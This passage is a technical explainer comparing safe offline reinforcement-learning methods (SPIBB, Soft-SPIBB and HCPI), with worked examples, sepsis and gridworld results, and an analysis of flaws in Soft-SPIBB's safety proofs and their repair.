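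The comparison also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Both are small MDPs whose states contain everything relevant, so SPIBB's model has the right form by construction. HCPI doesn't need this, which is its main advantage. In the sepsis studies, each state is a cluster of similar measurements, and patients in the same cluster can respond differently to the same treatment. More data would not remove the resulting errors from SPIBB's model. Importance sampling remains valid if the recorded probabilities are the ones the baseline actually used to choose its actions, because the environment's transition probabilities cancel out, whatever they depend on. It also works with continuous states, for which SPIBB's counts have no direct meaning.

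HCPI requires an environment that doesn't change over time. Thomas and colleagues warn that its guarantees are only approximate otherwise, and mention that advertising companies often retrain their policies every day for this reason. They also list HCPI's heavy computation as a main drawback, and Nadjahi and colleagues put its theoretical complexity at least an order of magnitude above that of their own methods.

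The two approaches can also be combined. Thomas and colleagues allow the candidate policy to come from any learning algorithm, so an analyst could train a SPIBB policy on one part of the log and test it on the other. SPIBB policies suit such a test better than Basic RL policies do, because every rare action keeps its baseline probability and so has a ratio of exactly 1. In the earlier state with four actions, the average squared weight is 1.93 for the Π_b-SPIBB policy and 5 for the Basic RL policy. Over ten such decisions, it grows to about 730 for SPIBB and 9.8 million for Basic RL. The test would still need a lot of data, but it would not rely on SPIBB's theorem or on the Markov assumption.

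### Are SPIBB's bounds Bayesian?

Laroche and colleagues write that importance sampling gives frequentist bounds, while SPIBB gives Bayesian ones. Satija and colleagues repeat this distinction in their paper on multi-objective SPIBB.

A frequentist bound with δ = 0.05 fails for at most 5% of the logs that a fixed environment might produce. The probability in a Bayesian bound is instead taken over the environments that might have produced the observed log, weighted by a prior belief about which are plausible.

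Suppose an action succeeded in all ten of its trials. Hoeffding's inequality, which is frequentist and uses no prior, gives a 95% lower limit of 0.61 for its success rate. A Bayesian who initially considered all success rates equally likely would conclude that the rate is above 0.76 with probability 95%, but this figure depends on the prior.

By this standard, SPIBB's theorem is frequentist, because its proof applies concentration inequalities to random samples from one true environment and uses no prior. Satija and colleagues also derive their error function from Hoeffding's inequality. The percentile criterion that inspired SPIBB is Bayesian, since its probability is over environments given the dataset. The beta bound of Wienhöft and colleagues fits the Bayesian label better than SPIBB's theorem does, because its calculation starts with a uniform prior over transition probabilities.

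### Several objectives at once

Satija and colleagues extended both approaches to problems with several rewards and compared them. The study is not independent, but its co-authors include an inventor of each method, Philip Thomas for HCPI and Romain Laroche for SPIBB.

The user gives each reward a weight, and the algorithm maximises the weighted sum. The new policy must also do at least as well as the baseline on every reward, up to the tolerance, with probability at least 1 − δ. A constraint on the weighted sum alone would let a large gain on one reward offset a loss on another.

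The SPIBB version builds on Soft-SPIBB, which caps the total change to the policy in each state with an error budget ε. For each reward, the SPIBB version also requires the new policy's actions in every state to be at least as good on average as the baseline's, according to the baseline's action values in M̂. Maximising the objective ensures this when there is only one reward, but with several, the algorithm solves a small linear programme in each state to satisfy all these requirements.

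The HCPI version computes a separate lower bound for each of the d rewards and uses δ/d in each test, so the chance of any wrong acceptance stays below δ. SPIBB's error function also has to cover all d rewards, but the effect is negligible because d enters only through a logarithm.

The comparison used 100 random 10×10 grids. The agent receives 1,000 points for reaching the goal and loses one point on each earlier step. A second reward subtracts one point for each action taken in a pit, and about 30% of the cells contain pits. A trial counts as a failure if the new policy does worse than the baseline on either reward. The baselines ranged from nearly random to nearly optimal, and the logs contained 10, 50, 500 or 2,000 runs.

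With δ = 0.1, both SPIBB and HCPI kept the failure rate below 10% at every log size. HCPI still used the t-test, but this is better evidence for it than the earlier benchmarks provided because it ran with a meaningful confidence level. Maximising the weighted sum in the estimated model failed often at every log size. Adding the per-reward conditions without SPIBB's budget reduced failures, but they remained common on small logs.

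SPIBB improved more than HCPI from the same amount of data once its budget was tuned. The researchers chose the settings for both methods on one random grid and then applied them to all 100, which is closer to real use than tuning on the test problems. In a smaller experiment with more kinds of pit, at least one setting of SPIBB kept this advantage with up to 17 rewards. With more rewards than that, both methods became so conservative that they mostly returned the baseline.

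### The sepsis data again

Satija and colleagues also applied both methods to records of 20,954 sepsis patients, sorted into 750 states, again with 25 treatments. One reward gave 100 for survival and −100 for death, as in the earlier sepsis study, but with γ = 0.99. The other subtracted 10 points whenever the policy chose a treatment with fewer than ten examples in the training data for that state. The table shows doubly robust estimates on held-out patients. Higher survival returns and lower rare-treatment penalties are better.

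| Policy | Survival, weight on survival only | Penalty, weight on survival only | Survival, equal weights | Penalty, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 64.78 | 13.58 | 64.78 | 13.58 |
| Weighted sum only | 97.68 | 27.64 | 87.17 | 2.41 |
| Per-reward conditions | 91.62 | 15.18 | 86.77 | 2.53 |
| SPIBB | 66.11 | 13.42 | 86.77 | 2.53 |
| HCPI | 65.95 | 13.37 | 86.37 | 2.58 |

SPIBB and HCPI appear to improve on the clinicians in every column, and the paper concludes that both respect the constraints. But the results give little evidence about which method is better.

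When only survival counted, HCPI probably returned the clinicians' own policy. Its survival return of 65.95 is identical to the clinicians' return in a separate experiment in the paper. Its standard deviation is also zero over what should be ten random splits of the patients, compared with 0.90 for the clinicians. If so, its apparent gain over the clinicians' average of 64.78 is only the difference between one split and the average of ten.

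With equal weights, the SPIBB row is identical to the row for the per-reward conditions alone. This is because, in the paper's results for different budgets, the return reaches 86.77 only when ε is too large to restrict the policy. The researchers also set δ to 1 in SPIBB's error function and tuned only ε, so the formal guarantee had a confidence level of zero.

The estimates are also doubtful. Survivors spent an average of 57 hours in intensive care, or about 14 decisions, so even if every patient survived, the average return would be about 100 × 0.99¹⁴ ≈ 87. The policy that maximised survival alone has an estimated return of 97.68, which would require every patient to survive and leave after about two decisions. Satija and colleagues caution that these estimates are only a proxy for real performance and that none of the policies is ready for hospital use.

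The policies also differed in the treatments they recommended. In 722 of the 750 states, clinicians most often give no vasopressor. The policy that maximised survival alone recommended a vasopressor in 562 of these states, while the SPIBB policy with equal weights did so in only 93. Most of this difference probably comes from the penalty on rare treatments, since the budget had no effect on the SPIBB policy and the weighted sum alone had an even lower penalty.

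## How does Soft-SPIBB allow small changes where data are scarce?

With a threshold of N∧ = 10, Π_b-SPIBB keeps the baseline's probability for an action with nine observations but can change the probability of an action with eleven by any amount. Estimation error shrinks with the square root of the count, so the errors of these two actions differ by only about 10%. The rule also treats an action with eleven observations the same as one with 11,000, whose error is about 32 times smaller.

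Soft-SPIBB replaces this all-or-nothing rule with a fixed budget for changes. The probability of any action in the log can change, but changes to actions with little data use up more of the budget. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes introduced the idea in a 2018 workshop paper, *Soft Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, and the full version followed in 2019.

### An error budget for each state

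Soft-SPIBB looks for the policy that performs best in the estimated model M̂, subject to one constraint in every state s:

Σ_a e(s,a) · |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε.

Each change in probability is multiplied by the action's error, and the sum must stay within the budget ε. The error function is

e(s,a) = √( (2/N(s,a)) · ln(2|S||A|/δ) ).

The error function is meant to bound the error in the baseline's estimated action value, as a fraction of V_max. If the bound holds, errors in these values can distort the estimated gain from changing the policy in one state by at most ε·V_max. The function has no 2^|S| term because it bounds one number for each state-action pair rather than a distribution over next states. Part of the theory in the 2019 paper uses a larger error function that includes this term, but the code in *spibb.py* that computes the errors omits it. The random-MDP experiment script, *soft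 randomMDPs main*, calls this code.

If an action never occurs in a state, its error is infinite, so it keeps exactly its baseline probability.

Π_b-SPIBB is the special case of Soft-SPIBB in which the error is infinite for rare pairs and ε/2 for all others. The probabilities of rare actions then cannot change. The absolute changes in a state's action probabilities add up to at most 2, so changes among well-observed actions use at most 2 × ε/2 = ε, which is always within the budget. Π_≤b-SPIBB is not a special case, because Soft-SPIBB counts lowering a probability against the budget as much as raising it.

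Other reinforcement learning methods, such as Trust Region Policy Optimization and Proximal Policy Optimization, also keep a new policy close to an old one. They limit the change regardless of how much data supports it, and they are designed for agents that keep collecting data. Nadjahi and colleagues argue that with a fixed log, such methods would be too conservative if they always measured the change from the baseline, and would produce the same result as Basic RL if they measured it from the latest policy.

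### Solving the problem exactly

Like the original algorithms, Soft-SPIBB alternates between evaluating the current policy in M̂ and improving it. Exact-Soft-SPIBB improves the policy by solving a linear programme in each state. The programme maximises the average Q-value of the state's actions, weighted by their probabilities under the policy, subject to linear constraints.

The absolute values in the budget constraint are not linear. One way to remove them would be to write a separate inequality for every combination of increases and decreases, but with the 25 treatments of the sepsis study, that would take about 34 million inequalities. Exact-Soft-SPIBB instead adds one extra variable z(s,a) per action, which must be at least as large as the change in either direction:

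π(a|s) − π_b(a|s) ≤ z(s,a),  π_b(a|s) − π(a|s) ≤ z(s,a),  Σ_a e(s,a) z(s,a) ≤ ε.

This takes only 51 inequalities for 25 treatments.

In the earlier state, the four actions have estimated values of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and baseline probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose their errors are 1, 0.2, 0.25 and 1, so action 2 has 25 times as many observations as action 1 or action 4. The table shows the exact solution for several budgets.

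| ε | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.18 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.796 | 0.2 | 3.192 |
| 0.305 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.68 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 3.7 |
| 1.055 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4.0 |

Moving probability from action 2 to action 3 is the improvement that uses the least budget, because both actions have small errors. A budget of 0.18 is enough to move all of it, which gives the Π_b-SPIBB policy. Another 0.125 is enough to reduce the probability of action 1 to zero, which gives the Π_≤b-SPIBB policy. The solver raises the probability of action 4 only after that, and it reaches the Basic RL policy with a total budget of 1.055. The probabilities change gradually as the budget grows, whereas they jump when N∧ changes. With other errors, the solution may not pass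 through the two SPIBB policies.

### A faster approximate solver

Approx-Soft-SPIBB avoids the linear programme. In each state, it starts from the baseline and does the following:

1. Take the action with the lowest estimated value.
2. Find the action that offers the largest gain in value per unit of its own error.
3. Move as much probability from the first action to the second as the budget allows.
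4. Subtract the cost, which is the amount moved times the sum of the two errors.
5. Continue with the next-lowest action until the budget runs out or only the best action is left.

In the example with ε = 0.3, the solver starts with action 1. Moving its probability to action 2 would gain 1 per unit moved, or 1/0.2 = 5 when divided by action 2's error. The same ratio is 2/0.25 = 8 for action 3 and 3/1 = 3 for action 4, so the solver chooses action 3. Moving all 0.1 uses 0.1 × (1 + 0.25) = 0.125 of ε and leaves 0.175.

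Action 2 comes next, and action 3 is again the best destination for its probability. Moving each unit of probability uses 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45 of the budget, so the remaining 0.175 allows a move of 0.175/0.45 ≈ 0.389. The final probabilities are about 0, 0.011, 0.789 and 0.2, with an estimated value of 3.189, compared with 3.192 for the exact solution.

The approximate solver does slightly worse than the exact solver because it ignores the error of the action that loses probability. The exact solver first moves probability from action 2 to action 3, which gains 2.2 per unit of budget, because removing all of action 1's probability gains only 1.6 per unit.

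The published versions move a little less at a time. The pseudo-code of Nadjahi and colleagues lets each of the two actions in a move use at most half the remaining budget, even if the other needs less than its half. The code in *spibb.py* has the same cap but tries several destinations for each action. The 2018 paper also had a simpler solver, which moves probability from all other actions to the best one in equal proportion until the budget runs out. With a total budget of 0.3, the results are:

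| Solver | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.004 | 0 | 0.796 | 0.2 | 3.192 |
| Approximate, full moves | 0 | 0.011 | 0.789 | 0.2 | 3.189 |
| Approximate, published code | 0 | 0.041 | 0.747 | 0.212 | 3.171 |
| Approximate, pseudo-code | 0 | 0.05 | 0.741 | 0.209 | 3.159 |
| Simple 2018 solver | 0.072 | 0.286 | 0.215 | 0.427 | 2.998 |

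The simple solver does worst because it spends most of its budget on action 4, whose estimate is poor.

The cap can also help. Suppose the error of action 1 were 3 instead of 1. Without the cap, the approximate solver would use the entire budget on action 1 and reach a value of 2.78. With the cap, the pseudo-code leaves some budget for action 2 and reaches 2.98. The exact solution has a value of 3.16.

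### Computing time

The approximate improvement step takes time on the order of |S||A|², compared with |S|³|A|³ for evaluating the policy. For the sepsis study's 100 states and 25 treatments, these figures are 62,500 and about 16 billion, so the improvement step adds almost nothing to the total running time.

Exact-Soft-SPIBB solves a linear programme for every state in every round. It uses the simplex method, which can take exponential time but is usually fast. When Nadjahi and colleagues timed both solvers on the gridworld, the exact version was much slower, and its running time grew linearly with the number of actions.

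Soft-SPIBB also has a model-free version. Its target for each logged transition is the reward plus the discounted average of the next state's Q-values, weighted by the action probabilities the solver has just computed for that state. With exact counts, it gives the same results as the model-based version.

### How the approximate solver can cycle

The approximate solver starts again from the baseline in every round, so the new policy may be worse than the previous one. Suppose the error of action 1 is 3, as above, and the estimated values are 1.1, 1, 3 and 4. Action 2 now has the lowest value, so the solver (without the cap) reduces its probability to zero. This uses little of the error budget and leaves some for action 1. The resulting probabilities are about 0.06, 0, 0.74 and 0.2.

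If the next evaluation changes the values to 1, 1.1, 3 and 4, action 1 becomes the worst. The solver then uses its whole budget on action 1 and leaves action 2 at a probability of 0.4. Under the new estimates, the average value falls from 3.07 with the old probabilities to 2.42 with the new ones. If the new probabilities change the estimates enough to reverse the order again, the algorithm can switch back and forth forever.

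To prevent this, Approx-Soft-SPIBB replaces the old probabilities in a state with the new ones only if the new ones have at least as high an average value under the current Q-values. The policy's value in M̂ then never falls from one round to the next, though the algorithm may still stop before it reaches the best policy the budget allows. The exact solver doesn't need this rule, because the previous policy is always among those it considers.

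### Results on random MDPs

Nadjahi and colleagues tested Soft-SPIBB on the random MDPs that have a second goal, with at least 100,000 repetitions. The main comparison used a strong baseline (η = 0.9), a budget of ε = 2 for Soft-SPIBB, and N∧ = 10 for the two original SPIBB algorithms.

Approx-Soft-SPIBB clearly outperformed both SPIBB algorithms in mean and 1%-CVaR. RaMDP, a method that penalises rarely observed actions, had a higher mean but, like Basic RL, was unsafe. Exact-Soft-SPIBB had a slightly higher mean than the approximate version but was slightly less safe, so the researchers judged that it did not justify the extra computation. A better solution in M̂ is not necessarily better in the true environment, because the estimates being maximised are noisy.

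They also tested one-step versions, which evaluate the baseline once and improve it once. These satisfy the conditions of a stronger theorem in the paper, but in practice they were no safer than the iterative versions and performed worse on large logs. A single step misses improvements that depend on changing the policy in other states. In the earlier example of a state that leads to the four-action state, the better choice showed up only in the second evaluation.

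For a stricter test, the researchers looked at the worst 0.1% of runs with ε = 2. In these runs, Soft-SPIBB fell slightly below the baseline only when the baseline was strong (η = 0.9) and the log had fewer than 20 trajectories. The only log size they tested below 20 was 10, or roughly 100 decisions for 200 state-action pairs.

The second goal favours Soft-SPIBB because actions that the baseline seldom takes may lead to it. The researchers write that they added this goal to show that Soft-SPIBB is less conservative than SPIBB while remaining safe. They also chose N∧ on MDPs without the second goal, but appear to have searched over ε on MDPs with it.

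The gridworld experiments in the 2018 paper had no such second goal, and their baseline was close to optimal. With ε = 2, the 2018 versions of Soft-SPIBB did best on small logs, but Π_b-SPIBB outperformed most of them on larger ones. Nadjahi and colleagues explain that the actions a near-optimal baseline rarely takes are mostly poor, so making them more likely usually does harm.

### How large the budget should be

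On the random MDPs with η = 0.9, the best values of ε for the 1%-CVaR were between 0.5 and 2, depending on how much safety the user would trade for average performance. Performance changed gradually with ε.

The error function helps explain these values. If every action in a state has an error of at most ε/2, the budget allows any change to the policy there. With 50 states, four actions and δ = 1, this happens once each action has 192 observations for ε = 0.5, 12 for ε = 2, and only 2 for ε = 5. A budget of 2 therefore removes the restriction on a state at about the same point as N∧ = 10. The main difference is that Soft-SPIBB can still change the probabilities of actions with less data than that.

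Soft-SPIBB can make large changes even where data are scarce. With ε = 2, it can move a probability of about 0.52 from an action with 100 observations to one with a single observation. In the earlier example with actions A and B, B looks perfect after its single trial in one log out of ten. In those logs, Soft-SPIBB with δ = 1 and ε = 2 always chooses B, as Basic RL does, and performance falls from 0.4996 to 0.1. With ε = 0.1 instead, B's probability rises by only about 0.06 and performance falls to 0.476. Π_b-SPIBB returns the baseline in both cases.

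Mistakes this large are probably less common in the random MDPs, where one lucky observation only makes an action appear to lead to the best of its four possible next states, and the other three may not be much worse.

In the 2018 gridworld experiments, Soft-SPIBB was unsafe when the budget was too large. That paper allowed each state a total of 2ε, so its ε = 5 corresponds to a budget of 10 in the later notation. With δ = 1, an action seen once has an error of 3.26, so no change among observed actions can use more than about 6.5 of the budget. The constraint therefore restricted only actions missing from the log.

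With ε = 0.05, Soft-SPIBB beat Π_b-SPIBB by a wide margin, but the comparison was uneven. Π_b-SPIBB had a threshold above 23,500, so it never improved on the baseline. Soft-SPIBB used a tighter error function, which would have given Π_b-SPIBB a threshold of about 4,200 for the same error. The 2019 comparison avoids this problem by using a threshold of N∧ = 10.

### A repeat by another group

In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, researchers who had not developed SPIBB repeated the random-MDP test 10,000 times, again with the second goal, and tuned each algorithm by grid search. Tuning gave ε = 2 and δ = 1 for Approx-Soft-SPIBB and N∧ = 10 for both original algorithms, so SPIBB's threshold did not cause its weaker result in 2019.

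Approx-Soft-SPIBB again beat both SPIBB algorithms in the mean and the 1%-CVaR. It also beat them on both measures on the Wet Chicken river, where the researchers designed the baseline by hand and did not move the goal afterwards. They left out Exact-Soft-SPIBB because of numerical problems.

Satija and colleagues chose Soft-SPIBB for their multi-objective method because it had better empirical results. But Engelen and colleagues (2025) and Galesloot and colleagues (2026) built on the hard threshold instead, possibly because Soft-SPIBB's safety proof had turned out to depend on an assumption that does not hold in general.

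## Is Soft-SPIBB provably safe?

Nadjahi and colleagues based their claim that Soft-SPIBB is provably safe on two theorems. The first requires a property that the full algorithm does not ensure, and the second makes an assumption that fails even on the random MDPs in their own experiments. The original algorithm therefore has no valid safety proof, but a modified version does.

### The two theorems of 2019

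The first theorem covers policies that stay within the error budget ε and are also "advantageous". A policy π is advantageous if, in every state,

Σ_a π(a|s) Q̂_b(s,a) ≥ Σ_a π_b(a|s) Q̂_b(s,a),

where Q̂_b is the baseline's action value in the estimated model M̂. According to the model, an agent that follows π for one decision and then returns to the baseline expects no loss. For such policies, the theorem limits the true loss in every state to εV_max/(1−γ), with probability at least 1 − δ.

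A single round of Soft-SPIBB gives an advantageous policy, because it increases this average. Later rounds use the action values of the latest policy instead of the baseline's. In the earlier example of a state that leads to the four-action state, the second evaluation raises the first action's value from 2.47 to 2.85, so the algorithm favours it over the second action, worth 2.7. The resulting policy is better in the model but not advantageous, because it favours the action with the lower value under the baseline. So only the one-step versions of Soft-SPIBB meet the theorem's conditions.

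The second theorem drops this condition. It uses the larger error function e_P, the bound on transition errors from the Π_b-SPIBB proof. In return, it assumes that there is a constant κ below 1/γ such that, for every state-action pair,

Σ_{s′,a′} P*(s′|s,a) π_b(a′|s′) e_P(s′,a′) ≤ κ e_P(s,a).

The left side is the average error at the next step if the baseline chooses the next action. With γ = 0.95, κ must be below 1.053, so the average error may grow by at most about 5% per step.

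The proof needs this assumption because the budget limits changes to an action's probability according to that action's own error. The budget allows larger changes for an action with many observations, but the action may lead to states with little data, and then its value is more uncertain than you would expect from its count. Under the assumption, errors one step ahead add at most γκ times the action's own error, errors two steps ahead add at most (γκ)² times that error, and so on. These terms have a finite sum, e_P(s,a)/(1−γκ), only if κ is below 1/γ.

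The theorem then states that the true gain is at least the estimated gain minus

2V_max · ‖d* − d̂‖₁ + ( (1+γ) / ((1−γ)²(1−κγ)) ) · εV_max.

Here d* and d̂ are the discounted numbers of visits that the baseline makes to each state in the true environment and in M̂. The bound would be very loose even if the assumption held. With γ = 0.95 and κ = 1, its last term is 15,600εV_max, compared with 20εV_max in the first theorem.

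### A counterexample with a single action

Scholl, Dietrich, Otte and Udluft refuted the assumption in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes* (2022). The argument goes back to Scholl's 2021 master's thesis, *Evaluation of Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*. The claim had already spread by then. For example, Simão and colleagues wrote in 2019 that Soft-SPIBB had a proved, though looser, bound.

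In the simplest case, the assumption fails because a state-action pair is missing from the log. That pair's error is then infinite, so the inequality cannot hold at any observed pair that might lead to it. Scholl considers two fixes, but neither makes the assumption hold. The first is to collect data until every pair appears. The second is to cap the error of unseen pairs at 2, the largest possible distance between two probability distributions.

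Suppose every run begins in the same state, which has only one action, and that action leads to one of n end states with equal probability. If the log contains N runs, the starting state has N visits and the end states share N visits. Errors are proportional to one over the square root of the visit count, so if each end state has exactly N/n visits, its error is √n times that of the starting state. An uneven split makes the average end-state error larger. That average is therefore always at least √n times the starting state's error, and the assumption fails whenever √n is greater than 1/γ.

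With two end states and 100 runs, an even split gives each end state 50 visits. The errors are then proportional to 1/√100 = 0.100 at the start state and 1/√50 = 0.141 at each end state, a ratio of 1.41. A split of 40 and 60 gives 1.44. With γ = 0.95, the assumption allows a ratio of only 1.05. Two end states are enough to violate the assumption for any γ above 0.71, and five are enough for γ = 0.5.

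The problem comes from branching. When an action leads to several states that the agent can reach in no other way, each of those states has fewer observations than the action itself. A longer log doesn't help, because all the errors shrink together, and neither does a different δ, because it multiplies every error by the same factor. It also doesn't matter that the runs end, because the ratio would be the same if each end state led back to the start.

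### The assumption on random MDPs

*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* also tests the assumption on the random MDPs from the 2019 experiments, to see whether it holds on more ordinary problems than the artificial example. The researchers found no baseline and dataset that satisfied the inequality at every pair for any discount factor above 0.6, and the benchmark uses 0.95.

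Scholl's thesis shows that the assumption was far from true. At γ = 0.95, with the error of unseen state-action pairs capped, at least 30 of the roughly 200 pairs violated the inequality even with logs of 10,000 trajectories, five times the largest log in the 2019 experiments. At γ = 0.7, at least 10 pairs still violated it.

The counterexample refutes the proof, but it doesn't show that Soft-SPIBB is unsafe. Every state in it has a single action, so the baseline is the only possible policy and no algorithm can do worse. The good results in the 2019 experiments also stand, because they didn't depend on the theorems. As Scholl points out, with ε = 2 and γ = 0.95 the first theorem permits a loss of 40 on problems where no return exceeds 1. The experiments also used δ = 1, which means a confidence level of zero.

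### Observed returns in place of model values

The first theorem also has a flaw, and this one can cause real losses. Its proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to the difference between the baseline's true action values and those in M̂. The inequality concerns averages of independent, bounded observations, whereas an action value in M̂ is the solution of a system of equations that involves the estimates for every pair the baseline might reach, including pairs with no data.

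In the earlier example with a million actions, suppose unseen actions in M̂ end the run without reward. The estimated value of continuing is then 0.32, below the 0.4 for stopping, although its true value is 0.5. Stopping and continuing each have about a million observations, so with δ = 0.05 their error bounds are about 0.006, and a budget of ε = 0.01 is enough for one-step Soft-SPIBB to switch entirely to stopping. The first theorem limits the loss to 0.01/(1−0.5) = 0.02, but performance falls by 0.05 on nearly every such log. Under this convention, the theorem is false as stated, like the one for Π_b-SPIBB.

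Scholl's correction replaces the model value with the average of the returns that actually followed the action in the log:

Q̂_D(s,a) = (1/n) Σ_i G_i,

where G_1 to G_n are the discounted sums of rewards from n visits to the pair onward. The baseline collected the log, so each of these returns has the baseline's true action value as its expected value, and Hoeffding's inequality applies. In the example, every run that continued had a return of 0.5, so Q̂_D is exactly right.

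The correction also replaces V_max, the limit on expected returns, with G_max, the limit on individual returns, because Hoeffding's inequality depends on the full range of individual returns. For example, a fair bet that pays 1 or −1 has an expected return of 0, but its individual returns range from −1 to 1.

The returns must also be independent. If a run visits the same pair twice, the two returns share all the rewards after the second visit. In problems with separate runs, the analyst can keep one return per pair from each run and discard the rest. For a process that never ends, Scholl suggests using only visits so far apart that discounting makes the overlap negligible. With γ = 0.95, a gap of 90 steps reduces the weight of the shared part to below 1%. Independence then holds only approximately, and discarding returns makes the error function larger. Scholl recommends this filtering only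 to users who want to rely on the theorem.

### Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB

The repaired algorithm, Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, still runs over many rounds and still uses M̂ to look for improvements. But in every round, the new policy must also be advantageous according to the observed returns:

Σ_a π(a|s) Q̂_D(s,a) ≥ Σ_a π_b(a|s) Q̂_D(s,a) in every state.

To enforce this, the algorithm keeps a running total for each state, starting at zero, in addition to the error budget. Moving a probability m from action a to action a′ changes the total by m · (Q̂_D(s,a′) − Q̂_D(s,a)), and the algorithm disallows any move that would make the total negative. A move that looks bad according to the observed returns is therefore possible only if earlier moves in the same state have raised the total enough to offset it.

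For a policy that satisfies this condition and the error budget, with independent returns, the theorem guarantees that

V^π(s) − V^π_b(s) ≥ −εG_max/(1−γ) in every state s,

with probability at least 1 − δ. Both values refer to the true environment. The proof starts from an exact formula for the difference between two policies:

V^π(s) − V^π_b(s) = Σ_s′ d_π(s′|s) Σ_a (π(a|s′) − π_b(a|s′)) Q_b(s′,a).

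Here Q_b is the baseline's true action value, and d_π(s′|s) is the discounted number of visits that the new policy makes to s′ after starting in s. The formula adds up, over all the states that the new policy visits, what each change of action would gain if the baseline took over afterwards. The rest takes three steps:

1. If Q̂_D replaces Q_b, the inner sum is at least zero in every state, because the policy is advantageous.
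2. The replacement causes an error of at most Σ_a e(s′,a) · G_max · |π(a|s′) − π_b(a|s′)| in each state, and the budget limits this to εG_max.
3. The discounted visits add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), so the total error is at most εG_max/(1−γ).

The proof does not rely on estimates of the new policy's action values, for which the log contains no direct evidence, so it requires neither the assumption about κ nor the term 2^|S|.

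The theorem also covers every policy that meets the two conditions, however the analyst found it. An analyst could run ordinary Soft-SPIBB and check the resulting policy against the observed returns. If the policy passes in every state, the theorem applies to it.

The extra condition rules out some real improvements. In the example with values of 2.47 and 2.7, switching to the first action helps only because the policy also improves in the next state. If the observed returns match the baseline's values, each unit of probability moved to the first action lowers the running total by 0.23. The total starts at zero and there is no third action to raise it, so the repaired algorithm never makes the switch. In tests with tuned settings, Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB performed only slightly worse than the original.

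### Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB

*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* also describes a variant without a guarantee, Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, which charges only for increases in probability:

Σ_a e(s,a) · max(0, π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)) ≤ ε.

The new variant relates to Soft-SPIBB as Π_≤b-SPIBB relates to Π_b-SPIBB, since the policy may drop rare actions without using any of the budget. In the four-action state, with the errors from the previous section, Soft-SPIBB needs a budget of 0.305 to reach the Π_≤b-SPIBB policy. The new variant needs only 0.125, the amount used by raising the probability of action 3 from 0.3 to 0.8. The researchers' tuned budgets for the new variant were half those for Approx-Soft-SPIBB on both benchmarks, and with these settings it performed best of the SPIBB family.

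The theorem's formula does not hold for this variant. In the earlier example of a single decision between a safe action and 100,000 risky ones, each tried once, with δ = 0.05, a budget of 0.005 is enough to give the safe action all the probability of the risky actions that failed. Performance falls by 0.025, five times the loss the formula allows. Under the original budget constraint, the same change would require a budget of about 1.4, because so many poorly observed actions lose probability.

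### A boat above a waterfall

Scholl and colleagues used the Wet Chicken benchmark to test how useful the repaired guarantee is in practice. The benchmark models a river, five positions long and five wide, that leads to a waterfall. The reward per step rises with each position toward the waterfall, up to 4 at the last one, and the process never ends.

The boat's position is (x,y), where x is the distance from the top and y the position across the river, each from 0 to 4. The current carries the boat 3y/5 positions downstream per step. Turbulence adds a random shift of up to 3.5 − 3y/5 positions in either direction, so the boat's movement is least predictable where the current is slowest. The person in the boat can drift, hold (paddle back one position), paddle back two positions, or move left or right. The simulator rounds the result to the nearest position.

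In the middle of the river, at (2,2), the current is 1.2 and the turbulence is at most 2.3. A drifting boat has about a 22% chance of going over the edge. A boat that holds cannot go over on that step and stays near x = 2 on average.

The hand-designed baseline steers toward (2,2) and paddles back at full strength once there, which is more cautious than necessary. In the bound test, it chose a random action 20% of the time, so the log contained every action. Its performance was 29.5, compared with 43.1 for the best policy.

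### What the guarantee was worth

With γ = 0.95, returns lie between 0 and 80. Subtracting a constant from every reward centres the returns on zero without changing which policy is best, so G_max is 40. The researchers set ε to 0.01, which gives a maximum loss of 0.01 × 40/0.05 = 8 and a guaranteed performance of 21.5. They required the bound to hold in at least 99% of runs.

They tested two error functions. The first is the usual one from Hoeffding's inequality, which depends only on the count. The second uses an inequality by Maurer and Pontil, which also takes account of how much the observed returns vary:

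e(s,a) = 2 · ( √( 2v · ln(4|S||A|/δ) / N(s,a) ) + 7 ln(4|S||A|/δ) / (3(N(s,a) − 1)) ),

where v is the sample variance of the returns after scaling them to a range of length 1. Suppose the returns have a standard deviation of 8 on their range of 80, so v = 0.01. For an action with 1,600 observations, the error is then about 0.055, compared with 0.113 under Hoeffding. With only 100 observations, the second term dominates, and the new error of 0.60 is worse than Hoeffding's 0.45.

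The table shows the 1%-CVaR of Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB over 10,000 repetitions. The guaranteed performance was 21.5 throughout.

| Steps in the log | Hoeffding | Maurer–Pontil |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 |
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 |
| 50,000 | 30.1 | 30.3 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 |

The bound held in every run, and even the worst 1% of runs averaged above the baseline. But even with a million steps of data, an average of 40,000 visits to each of the 25 positions, the Hoeffding version achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement in its worst runs, and the Maurer–Pontil version achieved a little over two fifths.

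The small budget explains this. In a position with 40,000 visits, the baseline takes its preferred action about 33,600 times and each of the others about 1,600 times. Hoeffding's inequality gives an error of about 0.025 for the preferred action and 0.113 for each of the others, so moving a probability of 1 from the preferred action to another would require a budget of 0.137. A budget of 0.01 allows a move of only about 0.07.

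A stronger guarantee would make the policy even more cautious. With ε = 0.005, the guaranteed performance rises to 25.5, but the 1%-CVaR after a million steps falls to 30.9 with Hoeffding and 33.2 with Maurer–Pontil. Under Hoeffding, reducing the guaranteed loss from 8 to 1 while allowing the same policy changes would take about 64 times as much data. Raising the confidence level had a much smaller effect, as lowering δ to 0.001 reduced the two CVaRs only to 31.9 and 34.9.

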